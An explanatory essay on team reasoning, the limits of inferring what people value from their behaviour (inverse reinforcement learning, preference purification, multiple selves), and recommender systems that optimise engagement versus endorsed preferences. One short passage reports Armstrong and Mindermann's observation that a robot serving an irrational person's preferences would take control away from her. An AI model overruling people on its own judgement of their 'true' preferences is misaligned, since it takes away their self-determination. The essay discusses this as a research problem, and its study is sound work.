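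The game theorist Ken Binmore objects that rational players can't cooperate in a true prisoner's dilemma. If the payoffs include everything that motivates a player, then a player who cooperates cannot have had those payoffs, and the theorist has analysed the wrong game. Gold and Sugden reply that the payoffs in the table are what a player wants when she thinks of herself as an individual. Binmore is right about a player who sees the game as a problem for her alone, but a player who sees it as a problem for the two of them has a different aim. Defining payoffs as whatever motivates a person would avoid the disagreement, but the payoffs would then depend on how she saw the game, which is what the two sides disagree about.

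The worker's case shows that team reasoning does not always lead to joining in. Suppose there are 400 workers, 300 strikers are enough to win, and each striker loses £400. The workforce would have the most money if exactly 300 struck and 100 stayed at work. But any 300 would do, so no single plan is best, and the worker cannot work out from team reasoning alone whether to strike. He needs something that singles out a plan, such as a shared aim that includes fairness between workmates or a vote that everyone should strike.

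### When only some people think as a group

The worker can't be sure that everyone else on the payroll thinks in terms of "we". Bacharach thought that whether a person does so depends on how she sees the situation. He compared this to how some people see a duck and others a rabbit in the same drawing. A player who notices that both would gain by cooperating may see a shared problem, while one who notices that the other could cheat her may see an opponent.

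Suppose that each player has a probability ω of seeing the game as a shared problem, and that anyone who doesn't will defect. In the dilemma with payoffs of 10, 8, 6 and 0, if everyone who sees a shared problem cooperates, the expected average is

8ω² + 5 × 2ω(1 − ω) + 6(1 − ω)² = 6 − 2ω + 4ω²

If they defect, it is 6. Cooperating is therefore better for the pair only when ω is above one half. At ω = 0.8, cooperating gives 6.96, but at ω = 0.4 it gives only 5.84, so a team reasoner should defect.

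In the dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the same reasoning implies that a team reasoner should cooperate even with someone who is certain to defect. She gets 0 and the other player gets 5, but their average of 2.5 is higher than the 1 each would get if both defected. Sugden's version avoids this unwelcome result because it requires a person to do her part only if she has reason to believe that the others will do theirs. This condition seems closer to how strikers think, since most of them would feel foolish rather than loyal if they were alone on a picket line.

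The philosopher Margaret Gilbert holds that people become a group by committing themselves to one another, and that each then has an obligation to the rest. On her view the union's vote matters because the members bound themselves by taking part in it, whereas for Bacharach it matters because it leads them to see the dispute as a shared problem. If a worker voted but never came to feel part of the group, Gilbert could say that he owes it to the others to strike, but Bacharach's theory gives him no reason to.

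### Acting as if one had the group's goals

Sen worked on the same problem before these theories appeared. As Cudd recounts, he proposed that players in a prisoner's dilemma could do better by acting as if they had preferences other than their own. They might act as if they had what Sen called "assurance game" preferences, under which they ranked mutual cooperation above taking advantage of the other player but still preferred to defect if the other defected. Or they might act as if they preferred to cooperate whatever the other did. A moral meta-ranking could put either set of preferences above the selfish one.

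Suppose both players act on assurance preferences, which we can represent by swapping the 5 and the 3 in the first dilemma. If one player expects the other to cooperate with probability p, cooperating is worth 5p and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p. She should cooperate only if p is more than one third, as in Hi-Lo. Sen's proposal removes the temptation to cheat, but each player still has to decide what to expect of the other. A player who preferred to cooperate whatever the other did would not need to predict the other's choice, but she would risk being exploited.

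Cudd explains why it could be rational for the players to act as if they had the new preferences. If both do, each gets 3 instead of the 1 she would get if both acted directly on their own preferences, so each does better by her own preferences. But a player would get 5 if only the other player acted this way. The argument therefore gives a reason to someone who asks what the two of them should do, but not to someone who asks only what she should do.

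Gold and Sugden classify Sen's proposal as a change of payoffs because each person still acts on her own ranking. This classification fits his early papers, but in 1986 he suggested that "we" may be the natural unit of decision. *Identity and Commitment* (Davis 2004) quotes a related passage in which Sen doubts that talk of what "we" demand is only a manner of speaking. If Sen meant this literally, the loyal worker's commitment displaces his individual goals only in the sense that he has stopped asking what he should do as an individual.

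### Whether people reason this way

The popularity of High does not prove that people use team reasoning. Someone who assumed that the other player would pick at random would also choose High, because its expected payoff would be 1, compared with 0.5 for Low. Researchers therefore need games in which team reasoning and simpler habits lead to different choices.

In 2008 the psychologist Andrew Colman and colleagues tested people on games in which individually rational players would not reach the outcome that was best for the pair. Participants in one experiment read realistic stories, and those in the other played abstract games. In both, most chose what was best for the pair. This counts against the theory that people only pursue their own payoffs, but kindness or crude guesses about what the other player would do could explain some of the choices.

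In a 2010 paper, Nicholas Bardsley, Sugden and colleagues tested team reasoning against guesswork more directly. They asked some participants to pick any item from a set, some to guess what others had picked, and some to match a partner's choice. If the set were three holiday islands and one dull inland town, people who tried to match by guessing what others like would choose an island. Team reasoners would look for a rule that both partners could follow, and might choose the town because it is the only item that stands out. One of the two experiments strongly supported team reasoning, while the other supported guesswork. The researchers concluded that how people reason depends on the context. A 2014 comparison by Colman's group was more favourable to guesswork.

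So some people probably use team reasoning sometimes, but these experiments don't show how common it is outside the laboratory. The participants are mostly strangers who have just met or never meet. If team reasoning depends on identifying with a group, it may be more common among workers who have been through several strikes together.

### One function, several, or a rule for switching

A worker might think as a union member during a strike and as an individual when he haggles over a used car. The argument for giving him one utility function is that he can compare the claims of both roles. For example, he would give up £400 for the strike but perhaps not his house. A function that includes whom he is dealing with and what the group has decided could represent all these trade-offs, much as Chen and Li's results allow for different weights on insiders and outsiders.

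In Hi-Lo, however, the worker's payoffs are 2, 1 and 0 whether he thinks as an individual or as part of a pair. One utility function describes everything he wants, but it does not determine whether he will reason his way to High, so it could leave out something that affects what he does.

The prisoner's dilemma provides the best case for representing a person's values with several utility functions. As an individual, a worker in the dilemma ranks defecting on a cooperator above mutual cooperation, by 5 to 3, but as a member of the pair he ranks mutual cooperation higher, by 3 to 2.5. Gold and Sugden hold that a person cannot reason from both points of view at once, so he never weighs the 5 against the 2.5. To combine the two functions into one, a theorist would have to invent relative weights that the worker doesn't use. But he is also a father, a neighbour and a citizen, and each role might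 add another function. Davis argues that a person must then be more than the sum of these memberships, someone who can step back and examine them. A separate function for each role would not represent that ability.

A third possibility is that the worker has one utility function and a rule for when to count the other members' payoffs along with his own. He may not need a second set of values, because the group's payoffs of 3, 2.5 and 1 are only averages of the individuals' payoffs. This account is simpler than giving him a separate function for every group. It also explains why someone might cooperate on one day and defect on another in the same game, without treating either choice as a mistake. It works less well for groups like the pub-savers, whose aim is not an average of what the members want.

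The switching account seems the most promising of the three for predicting what people do, though nobody has yet measured a rule for when people switch well enough to rely on it. Whether the account also describes what a person values depends on what makes the person switch. Bacharach treats the switch as a psological event that the person doesn't choose. The philosopher Susan Hurley thought people should decide which group to act with by asking which would best serve goals that don't depend on any group.

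A worker might join a strike because a rousing speech made him feel part of the workforce, and be glad of it a month later. Another might hear the same speech, join the strike, and later feel that the speaker had manipulated him. Both men switched from reasoning as "I" to reasoning as "we" at the same moment, and the same rule would predict the switch in both.

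## What behaviour can and cannot reveal

If two workers hear the same speech and join the same strike, an observer at the factory gate can't tell which of them will later feel that the speaker manipulated him. A similar problem arises with a single person who has only two options. Suppose a smoker lights up on eight days in ten, so the odds are 4 to 1. Under the noisy-choice rule, the utility advantage of smoking is then ln 4, or about 1.39, divided by β, her reliability in picking the better option. The observer has to assume a value for β:

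| Assumed β | Utility of smoking minus utility of abstaining |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 0.69 |
| −1 | −1.39 |

A negative β describes someone who tends to pick whatever is worse by her own standards. All three rows predict that she will smoke on eight days in ten. The first two differ only in their unit, if β is the same for all her choices, but the third implies that she would rather not smoke. Watching her for another year might give a more exact figure than eight in ten, but it would not show which row is right.

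An observer could try to infer β from her other choices. She almost always takes £10 over £5, so she seems to choose well. But this assumes that she wants more money, which the observer knows from living among people, not from her choices. It also assumes that she chooses as well about cigarettes as she does about money, and many smokers would say they don't.

### Any reward function fits

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show how general the problem is. They describe a person by a reward function R, which gives a number to each act in each situation, and a planner p, which is whatever turns those numbers into behaviour, including her biases and slips. Together they produce her policy π, the full list of what she does in every situation. A planner and a reward function are compatible with her behaviour if p(R)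 = π.

The observer in their proof knows her policy π completely, including what she would do in situations that have never arisen, so watching her would reveal nothing more. Even so, every reward function is compatible with her behaviour, because any of them can be paired with a planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. A machine can't avoid the risk of doing badly by acting cautiously either. Tom Everitt and colleagues had already shown that, whatever the machine does, there is some reward function by which it falls short of the best it could have done by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

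A scientist would normally deal with an excess of explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, and then describe three absurd pairs that are about as simple as any compatible pair can be:

| What she wants | How she chooses | What a trusting helper would do |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly what she does, in every situation | She takes the act with the highest immediate reward | Help her to go on as she is |
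| Anything except what she does | She takes the act with the lowest immediate reward | Stop her from doing whatever she does |
| Nothing | She does what she does, whatever the rewards | Nothing in particular |

These three pairs are simple. Running the planner of the simplest compatible pair on its reward function gives π, and a few more lines of code turn π into any of the three, so each is at most a few lines longer than the simplest pair.

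A sensible explanation is just as easy to reverse. Suppose the right one is that the smoker values her health but gives in to cravings. We can negate all her rewards and have the planner negate whatever rewards it receives, which adds two minus signs to the program. In the new explanation, she wants to be ill but plans as if she wanted the opposite, and her behaviour is the same.

Some reversals are more plausible. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only four tens could beat, but Bob is betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want his money and be calling because the odds favour her. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his manner that he has the four tens. Her rewards in the second case are the exact negatives of those in the first. Someone who could inspect her reasoning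 might find out which case it was, but only if they knew what the parts of that reasoning stood for.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove their results about the absurd and reversed pairs for any reasonable programming language. The language has to be reasonable because one could be designed to express the right pair in a single character. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that the right pair is more complex than the absurd ones. One argument for this is that human biases need a long description. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine, and the right planner would have to include such details. Another argument is that judgements about what is rational vary between cultures, and one person's judgements can depend on how a question is worded. Even if the conjecture were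 false, simplicity could not identify the right pair, because it cannot distinguish that pair from its reverse.

People nevertheless work out what others want every day, and often agree about who is being foolish. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and how well they pursue it, and that observation alone cannot supply these assumptions. Designers would have to give a machine some of them before it could learn the rest from behaviour.

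### Giving the planner a bias

One such assumption is that people overvalue whatever is immediately available. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, point out that a model could accurately predict the behaviour of a regretful daily smoker and still be wrong about what she values. They replace the usual planner, which makes only random errors, with one that is also systematically impatient. An outcome at a delay of d counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full utility, where k measures how impatient the person is.

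If k is 1 and d is in days, someone will take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only $55 to her now. But she will prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because they are worth $3.44 and $3.23 to her now. On day 30, she will change her mind and take the $100.

Evans and colleagues imagine a diner who prefers a vegetarian café to a doughnut shop but gives in to temptation when she is near the shop. If she is naive, she doesn't foresee this, so she takes the shortest route to the café, which passes the shop, and goes in for a doughnut. If she is sophisticated, she foresees it and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

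The observer starts with a range of possible people, who differ in their tastes, beliefs, impatience, foresight and proneness to random error. The observer then uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to those who would be more likely to take the observed routes. In one example, the diner ends up at a doughnut shop twice and at the café once. A model that treats her as a planner without impatience implies that she prefers doughnuts. The fuller model gives a probability of 0.59, only slightly better than even, that she prefers the café, even though she went there less often.

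Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to rate explanations of routes like these, after showing them earlier trips on which the diner had gone to the café. Participants gave the highest ratings to explanations that mentioned giving in to temptation or avoiding it. This suggests that the model's assumptions resemble those that people make about one another. It does not show that the assumptions are correct, since the diner was imaginary and had no actual preferences.

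Suppose that a cigarette gives the smoker 4 units of pleasure now and costs her c units of health a day later, and that abstaining is worth 0. At the moment of choice, smoking is worth 4 − c/(1 + k) to her. Suppose the observer somehow knows the 4, and also knows how error-prone she is, so that smoking on eight days in ten corresponds to an advantage of half a unit. The health cost must then be 3.5 × (1 + k):

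| Assumed impatience k | Inferred health cost | Pleasure minus health cost, with no discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 3.85 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 4.20 | −0.20 |
| 1 | 7.00 | −3.00 |

Raising k from 0.1 to 0.2 reverses the conclusion about whether cigarettes are worth it for her. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) notes that the discount rate is a free parameter in inverse reinforcement learning, so researchers have to assume a value or fit one to the data. They could fit k here by having her decide a day in advance whether to smoke. If k is 1, she will usually decide not to. But she would choose to smoke about 77% of the time if k were 0.1 and about 72% if it were 0.2, so distinguishing those two values would take hundreds of decisions.

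In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate accept that the standard models of how people choose are wrong in most applications, and ask how wrong a model can be before the inferred rewards are wrong too. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they add that no model of human behaviour will ever be completely accurate. Their analysis suggests that even very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred rewards. A more realistic model is still an improvement, but a designer can't assume that the rewards inferred from it will be close to correct.

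Even knowing the correct k would not settle whether the last column shows what the smoker really prefers. Evans and colleagues treat undiscounted utility as a person's real preference. If k is 1, the smoker therefore really prefers to abstain, by 3 units, although she prefers to smoke whenever she has the chance. According to *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences*, some economists who remove impatience in this way think the person truly has the patient preference, while others think only that she should have followed it. But a person may approve of her impatience because she wants to live for the moment. Her discounting would then belong in her reward function rather than her planner, and her behaviour would be exactly the same.

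If a machine attributes a person's discounting to a flaw in how she plans, rather than to her preferences, it has a reason to overrule her. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from her, and that their formalism cannot yet represent self-determination.

### Locks, regrets and wishes

The smoker's attitude to her impatience might settle whether it is a flaw, even if her behaviour won't. She may show this attitude by buying a time-locked box for her cigarettes. Suppose an observer thinks she is equally likely to be contented or conflicted, and that 2% of contented smokers and 20% of conflicted ones would buy such a box. If she buys one, the probability that she is conflicted rises from 50% to 91%. If she doesn't, it falls only to 45%, because most conflicted smokers don't buy one either. A naive smoker with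 a k of 1 expects to abstain tomorrow, so she sees no need for a lock.

Even buying the lock shows only that in the morning she did not want to smoke that evening, not that she wants to lose the craving.

Regret is hard to interpret because by the next morning the pleasure is over and only the harm is left. A patient smoker, for whom the pleasure of a cigarette was worth 4 and the harm was 3.5, might wince at her cough as much as an impatient one would. An observer would learn more by asking a smoker whether she would give up last night's pleasure to undo the harm. The patient smoker would say no. But a smoker who says yes might be expressing shame that she learned from other people and would lose on reflection.

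The most direct evidence of what the smoker wants is what she says she wants. In the blog post *Learning (meta-)preferences*, Armstrong considers a machine that assumes people know their own reward functions and try to maximise them. When a person's words and acts conflict, this assumption is false, and the machine could equally well conclude that either the words or the acts express her true preferences. He suggests that the machine treat an influence on her choices as a bias only if, at some level of reflection, she regards it as one. The smoker's wish to be rid of her craving would then be evidence that the craving belongs to her planner and not to her rewards. If a man were happy to be impatient, the machine would not treat his impatience as a bias.

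The theorem also applies to what people say, because speaking is behaviour. A smoker with a reversed planner could say "I wish I didn't want these" and mean the opposite. The machine has to assume that people mostly mean what they say about themselves. That is a normative assumption too, but many people would accept it more readily than a rule that their impatience is always a mistake.

A machine could influence a person's answers by its choice of questions, so Armstrong suggests relying on evidence it could not have affected, such as her behaviour over the past year. For simplicity, he also lets higher-order preferences override lower ones, though he admits it isn't clear how to weigh them. A person may endorse the rule that her choice between two desserts should not depend on whether a third is available. She may then think of a guest who politely takes the second-largest slice of cake,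 and approve of that choice too. Someone who recorded only her general rule would wrongly treat the guest's good manners as a bias.

### True preferences in a faulty shell

Welfare economists face a similar problem. Many judge policies by how well they satisfy people's preferences, but people's choices can depend on things that seem irrelevant. In one experiment, workers picked a chocolate bar or an apple to receive a week later, and their picks depended on whether the researchers asked early or late in the afternoon. Some economists respond by correcting people's preferences before using them, an approach that *The Econ within or the Econ above?* (Beck, 2022) discusses as "preference purification". Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, for example, would use only the preferences that stay the same when such conditions change. Purifying someone's preferences in effect attributes part of her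 behaviour to her planner and keeps the rest as her rewards.

In 2016 the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden objected that this presupposes a rational agent with consistent preferences inside each person, surrounded by a psychological shell that distorts what it wants. Purifying someone's preferences then means working out what the agent would want without the distortion. But no plausible psychological theory supports the existence of such an agent, so there may be no underlying preferences for the economist to find. The workers, for example, might have had no settled preference between apples and chocolate for the time of day to distort.

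Daniel Hausman replied that purification does not need an inner agent. He described a woman who cares about her health and knows that sugar is bad for it, but binges on it and regrets each binge immediately. It seems uncontroversial that she would not binge if she were fully rational, and we can see this from her other attitudes without assuming an inner agent. Infante and colleagues answered that the example makes sense only if we assume such an agent.

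Beck tries to break the deadlock by separating two ideas of rationality. On the procedural idea, a preference is rational if the right kind of reasoning produced it, so it is natural to look for something inside the person that does the reasoning. On the structural idea, a person is rational if her attitudes fit together properly, however she came by them. Purified preferences are then the ones she would have if her attitudes fit together in this way, even if she has not yet formed them.

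This removes the inner agent, but a person's attitudes can be made consistent in more than one way. The smoker wants cigarettes, wishes she didn't want them, and cares about her health. She could make these attitudes consistent by giving up smoking, or by deciding that she cares more about cigarettes than about a long life and dropping the wish. Hausman's example seems easy because nearly everything he mentions about the woman counts against her eating sugar. If she also said that a life of careful eating would not be worth living, her purified preferences would be less clear.

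Infante and colleagues also suggest a more modest interpretation of purification, in which economists may simply be adjusting people's preferences to fit a model. Similarly, an economist whose model gives every job seeker one location might assign someone with two homes to one of them. Beck objects that adjusting preferences in this way imposes the economist's standards on the people concerned, so the result is poor evidence of their welfare. The same objection would apply to a programmer who adjusted a user's choices so that a reward function would fit them.

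Some mistakes are still obvious. *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* repeats Bernheim and Rangel's example of American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road and are hit by traffic from the right. Nobody thinks they enjoy the risk, and they would call it a mistake themselves. A man who breaks his diet by eating an ice cream is a less obvious case, because he may decide that the diet was never really his idea.

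### One preference or several

Even perfect consistency doesn't show that a person's choices come from one set of preferences, although purification assumes that they should. Ferreira (2017) proves in *Conflicted Individuals* that any choices that fit a single ranking also fit a majority vote among several "selves", each of which only sorts the options into acceptable and unacceptable.

Suppose the smoker always takes a cigarette over chewing gum, and gum over nothing. A single ranking explains this, but so does a vote between two selves, one that accepts only the cigarette and another that accepts the cigarette or the gum. The cigarette beats gum by one vote to none, because the second self is indifferent. Gum beats nothing by one vote to none, and the cigarette beats nothing by two votes to none. Likewise, an organisation's consistent decisions could come from one boss or a committee.

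Ferreira does not think this always matters. A shop that wants to know how many cigarettes to order can ignore the difference. When it does matter, as in judging someone's welfare, he recommends first checking whether both explanations are plausible in the circumstances and then using other evidence, such as what people say about their choices, though they may misremember or lie. Other economists would choose the simpler explanation if all else failed, but Ferreira notes that simplicity seems a poor guide to how someone actually decided, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result supports him.

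Inconsistent choices can be more revealing. Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, gives an example with diners who order from many different menus. Each menu lists at least two of the same ten main courses, and some also list frogs' legs. When frogs' legs are listed, the diners assume the chef is skilled and tend to order difficult dishes. Otherwise, they tend to order easy ones, and in both cases they occasionally make errors. An analyst who knows none of this looks for the rankings that best explain their orders. One ranking explains about 47% of the orders and two explain 93%, but a third adds only 3 percentage points. The analyst can reasonably conclude that there are two rankings and some error.

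Liang's method penalizes each extra ranking, so the analyst adds one only if it explains enough choices. With enough data, the method very probably finds the right number of rankings if the rankings differ enough and errors are rare enough. Identifying the rankings is harder, because many different sets of rankings allow exactly the same choices. Liang shows that information about the context of each choice can sometimes solve this problem.

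Neither the rankings inferred from someone's choices nor the number of rankings shows what that person values. The diners want a well-cooked dinner throughout, and they treat frogs' legs on the menu only as evidence of what the kitchen can do. The method also reveals little if the smoker's record contains only smoking and abstaining, because a second ranking would explain every abstention, even one that happened because she had mislaid her lighter. Knowing that she abstains only when her children are at home would help, but she might have different values as a parent or just not want them to breathe the smoke.

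### Working out what people want together

The workers on strike raise the opposite possibility, that several people act on one goal. The cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues modelled this in 2016 with games in which two players move around a grid and can help or obstruct each other. When the players cooperate, the model gives them a joint goal and has them plan much as in team reasoning. An observer can run the model in reverse to infer from a player's moves whether she is cooperating or competing.

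Michael Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues extended the approach to larger groups in 2019. In their games, a hunter can catch a hare alone, but catching a stag, which is worth more, takes more than one hunter. The model compares different ways of dividing the hunters into teams to find which would make their movements most likely. Its inferences about who was working with whom were close to those of people who watched the same games.

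Suppose an observer sees a hunter walk past a hare she could easily catch and head towards a stag. The observer thinks she would do this 90% of the time if she were hunting as part of a team, but only 20% of the time if she were hunting for herself. If the observer considered the two equally likely beforehand, the probability that she is part of a team is now 82%. If she passes a second hare, it rises to 95%.

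The observer's 20% depends on what a selfish hunter would expect. A selfish hunter who was sure that another hunter was going for the stag would go for it too, because her share would be worth more than a hare. It is easier to tell a committed hunter from a selfish one when the hunter does something for the plan that doesn't benefit her, such as staying to help carry the other hunter's share or going out of her way to warn him when she has to leave. A purely selfish hunter would do neither unless she wanted his help another day.

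Someone who saw 400 workers on the picket line could likewise explain their presence by a joint goal, by each worker's sense of fairness, or by fear of being shunned. Models of joint planning can represent a goal that isn't any one person's, which inverse reinforcement learning for individuals cannot. But these models still assume that the team has one reward function and that whoever plans as part of the team acts on it.

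### Inferring values from other values

However good a machine's assumptions are, most of what a person values will never show in her behaviour, because she will never get the chance to act on it. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) writes that he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, although he has never had to run away from one. He is also sure that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, values the same thing, because he can infer it from other things the cousin almost certainly values, such as health.

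He proposes that machines should reason in this way too. People value many things because they expect them to lead to others. The value of an outcome o is then

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Here r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake. The impact of o on another outcome xᵢ is the difference she thinks o makes to her chances of xᵢ, multiplied by how much she cares about xᵢ.

In his main example, Miriam gets a flu vaccination. Suppose having flu would be 10 units worse for her than not having it, and she thinks the vaccine would reduce her risk from 40% to 10%. Being vaccinated is then worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 units to her, even if she attaches no value to vaccination itself. If she thought the vaccine was useless, it would be worth nothing to her. A machine can also use her choice to infer how much she values avoiding flu. If she gets vaccinated knowing it will give her a sore arm,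 and a sore arm is 1 unit worse for her than not having one, avoiding flu must be worth more than 3.3 units to her.

An ordinary utility function can represent that Miriam values being vaccinated and that she values not having flu, but not that she values the first because of the second. De Font-Reaulx thinks this is why researchers have overlooked the connection. A machine that sees her get vaccinated may infer that being vaccinated is rewarding in itself, and keep offering her flu jabs after flu has died out. He also argues that values connected in this way are easier to predict than researchers usually suppose, even for disasters nobody has yet faced. This challenges how machines represent values more than it challenges the assumption of a single utility function, since V still gives every outcome one number.

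The approach works better for some values than others. If a worker strikes because he wants burdens shared fairly, a machine could infer that he would also object to someone taking more than their share of the hardship fund. It would do worse with the airline passenger who lowered his window shade when a stranger asked, because he was following a rule rather than pursuing a further outcome he valued.

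A machine could also clarify a second-order preference. The smoker may wish she did not want cigarettes only because wanting them leads her to smoke, and smoking causes illness. In that case, she should lose the wish if cigarettes became harmless. If she would keep it, she must have another reason, perhaps that she dislikes being ruled by a craving. The machine could ask her whether she would keep the wish, and her answer would help it predict what she would think of other habits.

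But the method assumes that people pursue what they value sensibly, and we don't know whether the smoker does. Suppose that the damage to her health makes smoking worth 3 units less to her. If β is 1 and she chooses well apart from random error, the total value of smoking is 1.39, so she must value the act itself at 4.39. If she is impatient, she may value the act at only 1 and smoke because the pleasure comes before the harm. Knowing how much she values her health establishes the loss of 3 units, but doesn't determine whether she values the act at 4.39 or 1.

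De Font-Reaulx ends with a different smoker, who values smoking only because he falsely believes it is almost harmless. A machine with information about how much he cares about his health could predict that he would want to stop if he learned the truth. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether it should help him smoke in the meantime.

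## Learning from what people choose or from what they endorse

A machine could help the man who thinks smoking is almost harmless to get what he chooses now, or what he would approve of after learning more and thinking it over. Companies that recommend videos or train chatbots already face a similar choice, because they can learn from what people click on, or from what people say they want or are glad to have seen. Researchers have used these systems to measure how much the two kinds of evidence differ.

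### A user in two parts

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, imagine a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps without thinking. The host might conclude that she loves crisps and refill the bowl, but she hopes he will take it away. If she had finished a bowl of salad, he would probably be right to refill it. A platform that ranks posts by clicks and viewing time is in the host's position, and could make its users worse off even if the people running it wanted only to make them happy.

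Kleinberg and colleagues model a user as having an impulsive part and a reflective part. She looks at items one at a time. With probability p, which they call the "moreishness" of the content, an item appeals to her impulsive part, and she moves on to the next without deciding anything. Otherwise her reflective part decides whether to stay. The reflective part gets an average value of v from each item for as long as it remains interested, and after each item it remains interested with probability q, which they call the content's span. For each item she looks at, she also gives up W, the value of whatever else she could be doing.

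She enjoys an average of 1/(1 − q) items before she has had enough. She then keeps going until an item fails to appeal to her impulsive part, which takes an average of p/(1 − p) further items. These give her nothing and cost her W each. If she visits at all, then on average:

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to her = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The platform observes only the session length. Suppose that W is 1 and the platform tries three changes to its feed:

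| Feed | v | q | p | Items per session | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Holds her interest for longer | 3 | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| Harder to stop | 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| Padded | 1.5 | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 4.5 |

Each change adds four items to her session, so they would score equally on a test of engagement, even though only one of them is good for her. The padded feed might be a long series of repair videos when one short video would have been enough, so a platform that relies on engagement can misjudge what is good even for a user with no inner conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the feed with the longest sessions is worse for her than the best available feed, it must either be more moreish than the best feed or have a longer span and a lower value.

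If the original feed is made more and more moreish, her sessions lengthen and engagement climbs steadily, then drops to zero. At p = 0.9 she looks at 14 items, and the visit is worth 1 to her. At p = 0.92 she would waste 11.5 items on average, more than the 10 units she would gain, so she stops visiting.

But moreishness isn't always bad for her. Suppose posts that are harder to resist are also better, so that v = 3 + p. The value of a visit then rises from 10 to about 11.5 as p goes from 0 to 0.55. As p rises further, her sessions keep getting longer but their value to her falls, reaching zero at nearly 20 items.

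A platform could learn more by asking users how long they had wanted to stay. If they wanted 5 items and looked at 9, the extra 4 imply p is 0.8. The platform could also add reminders to take a break. Suppose one item in ten is a reminder, which has no value or moreishness and doesn't use up a user's interest. In the feed with p = 0.9, her sessions would fall from 14 items to about 10, and their value would rise from 1 to about 5. In the original feed, the same reminders would only be a nuisance.

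Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective part's preferences are the user's actual ones, but their model doesn't establish this. A man might plan to study every evening but keep answering messages from a lonely friend. If he answers on impulse, the model counts the time as wasted, even though keeping to his plan might make him a worse friend and no happier.

### Comparing the two targets

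In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) built one recommender for people's actual preferences and another for their ideal preferences. They first asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read each of 52 news articles and how much they would ideally want to, then trained models on the answers to predict both kinds of preference. In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 of the articles. Each then received a recommendation from the remaining ten, chosen according to actual preferences, according to ideal preferences, or at random.

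The main comparison covers 2,504 people for whom the two recommenders would have picked different articles:

| Outcome | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again (out of 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

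Everyone had to read the article, including those who had not chosen it, so differences in who clicked don't explain the differences in how people felt afterwards. The recommender based on ideal preferences was more likely to recommend personal finance tips and less likely to recommend a celebrity paternity scandal. People who received its recommendations also said they would pay about 19% more per month for the service, though nobody had to pay.

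It isn't surprising that people felt better off after reading what they thought they ideally should read. Someone who believes she ought to learn about pensions will probably say that an article about pensions did her good, even if she never saves more. The readers also gave up some enjoyment, and whether that was worthwhile depends on how much they cared about it, which neither score measures.

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied the real feeds of 806 Twitter (now X) users, recruited in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants answered questions about all these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

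Compared with the most recent tweets, the engagement-based algorithm's picks expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility between political camps (0.24). They also made readers feel worse about their political opponents (0.17). Participants said they wanted the algorithm's picks slightly more than the recent tweets overall (0.06), but they wanted its political picks less than the recent political tweets (0.18).

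People may engage with political posts because they reject them. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, a study from August 2026, found that X's feed amplified content at odds with many users' values, particularly those of Democrats. It suggests that Democrats reply to posts they object to and that the algorithm responds by showing them more such posts, but it leaves a causal test to future work. A woman who replies to every post that mocks refugees may dislike doing it and still think somebody should. Her replies would be close to commitment in Sen's sense, but a feed that learned from them would wrongly treat them as a sign that she likes such posts.

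People can also express what they endorse by acting in advance, as subjects did when they chose menus in the temptation experiments. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's *Digital Addiction* (2022) reports an experiment with 1,933 participants (The Hamilton Project, *Digital addiction*, 2026). Some received a phone function that let them set daily limits on their future use of each app. They usually could not override a limit immediately. Setting limits was optional, but having the function substantially reduced their use. Other participants received $2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use over three weeks. They continued to use it less after the payments stopped, which suggests that social media use is partly a habit.

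From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. For someone who spends two hours a day on it, that would be about 37 minutes. The estimate gives priority to the plans people make in advance, but a person who sets a limit on Sunday and resents it on Tuesday might think the limit was the mistake.

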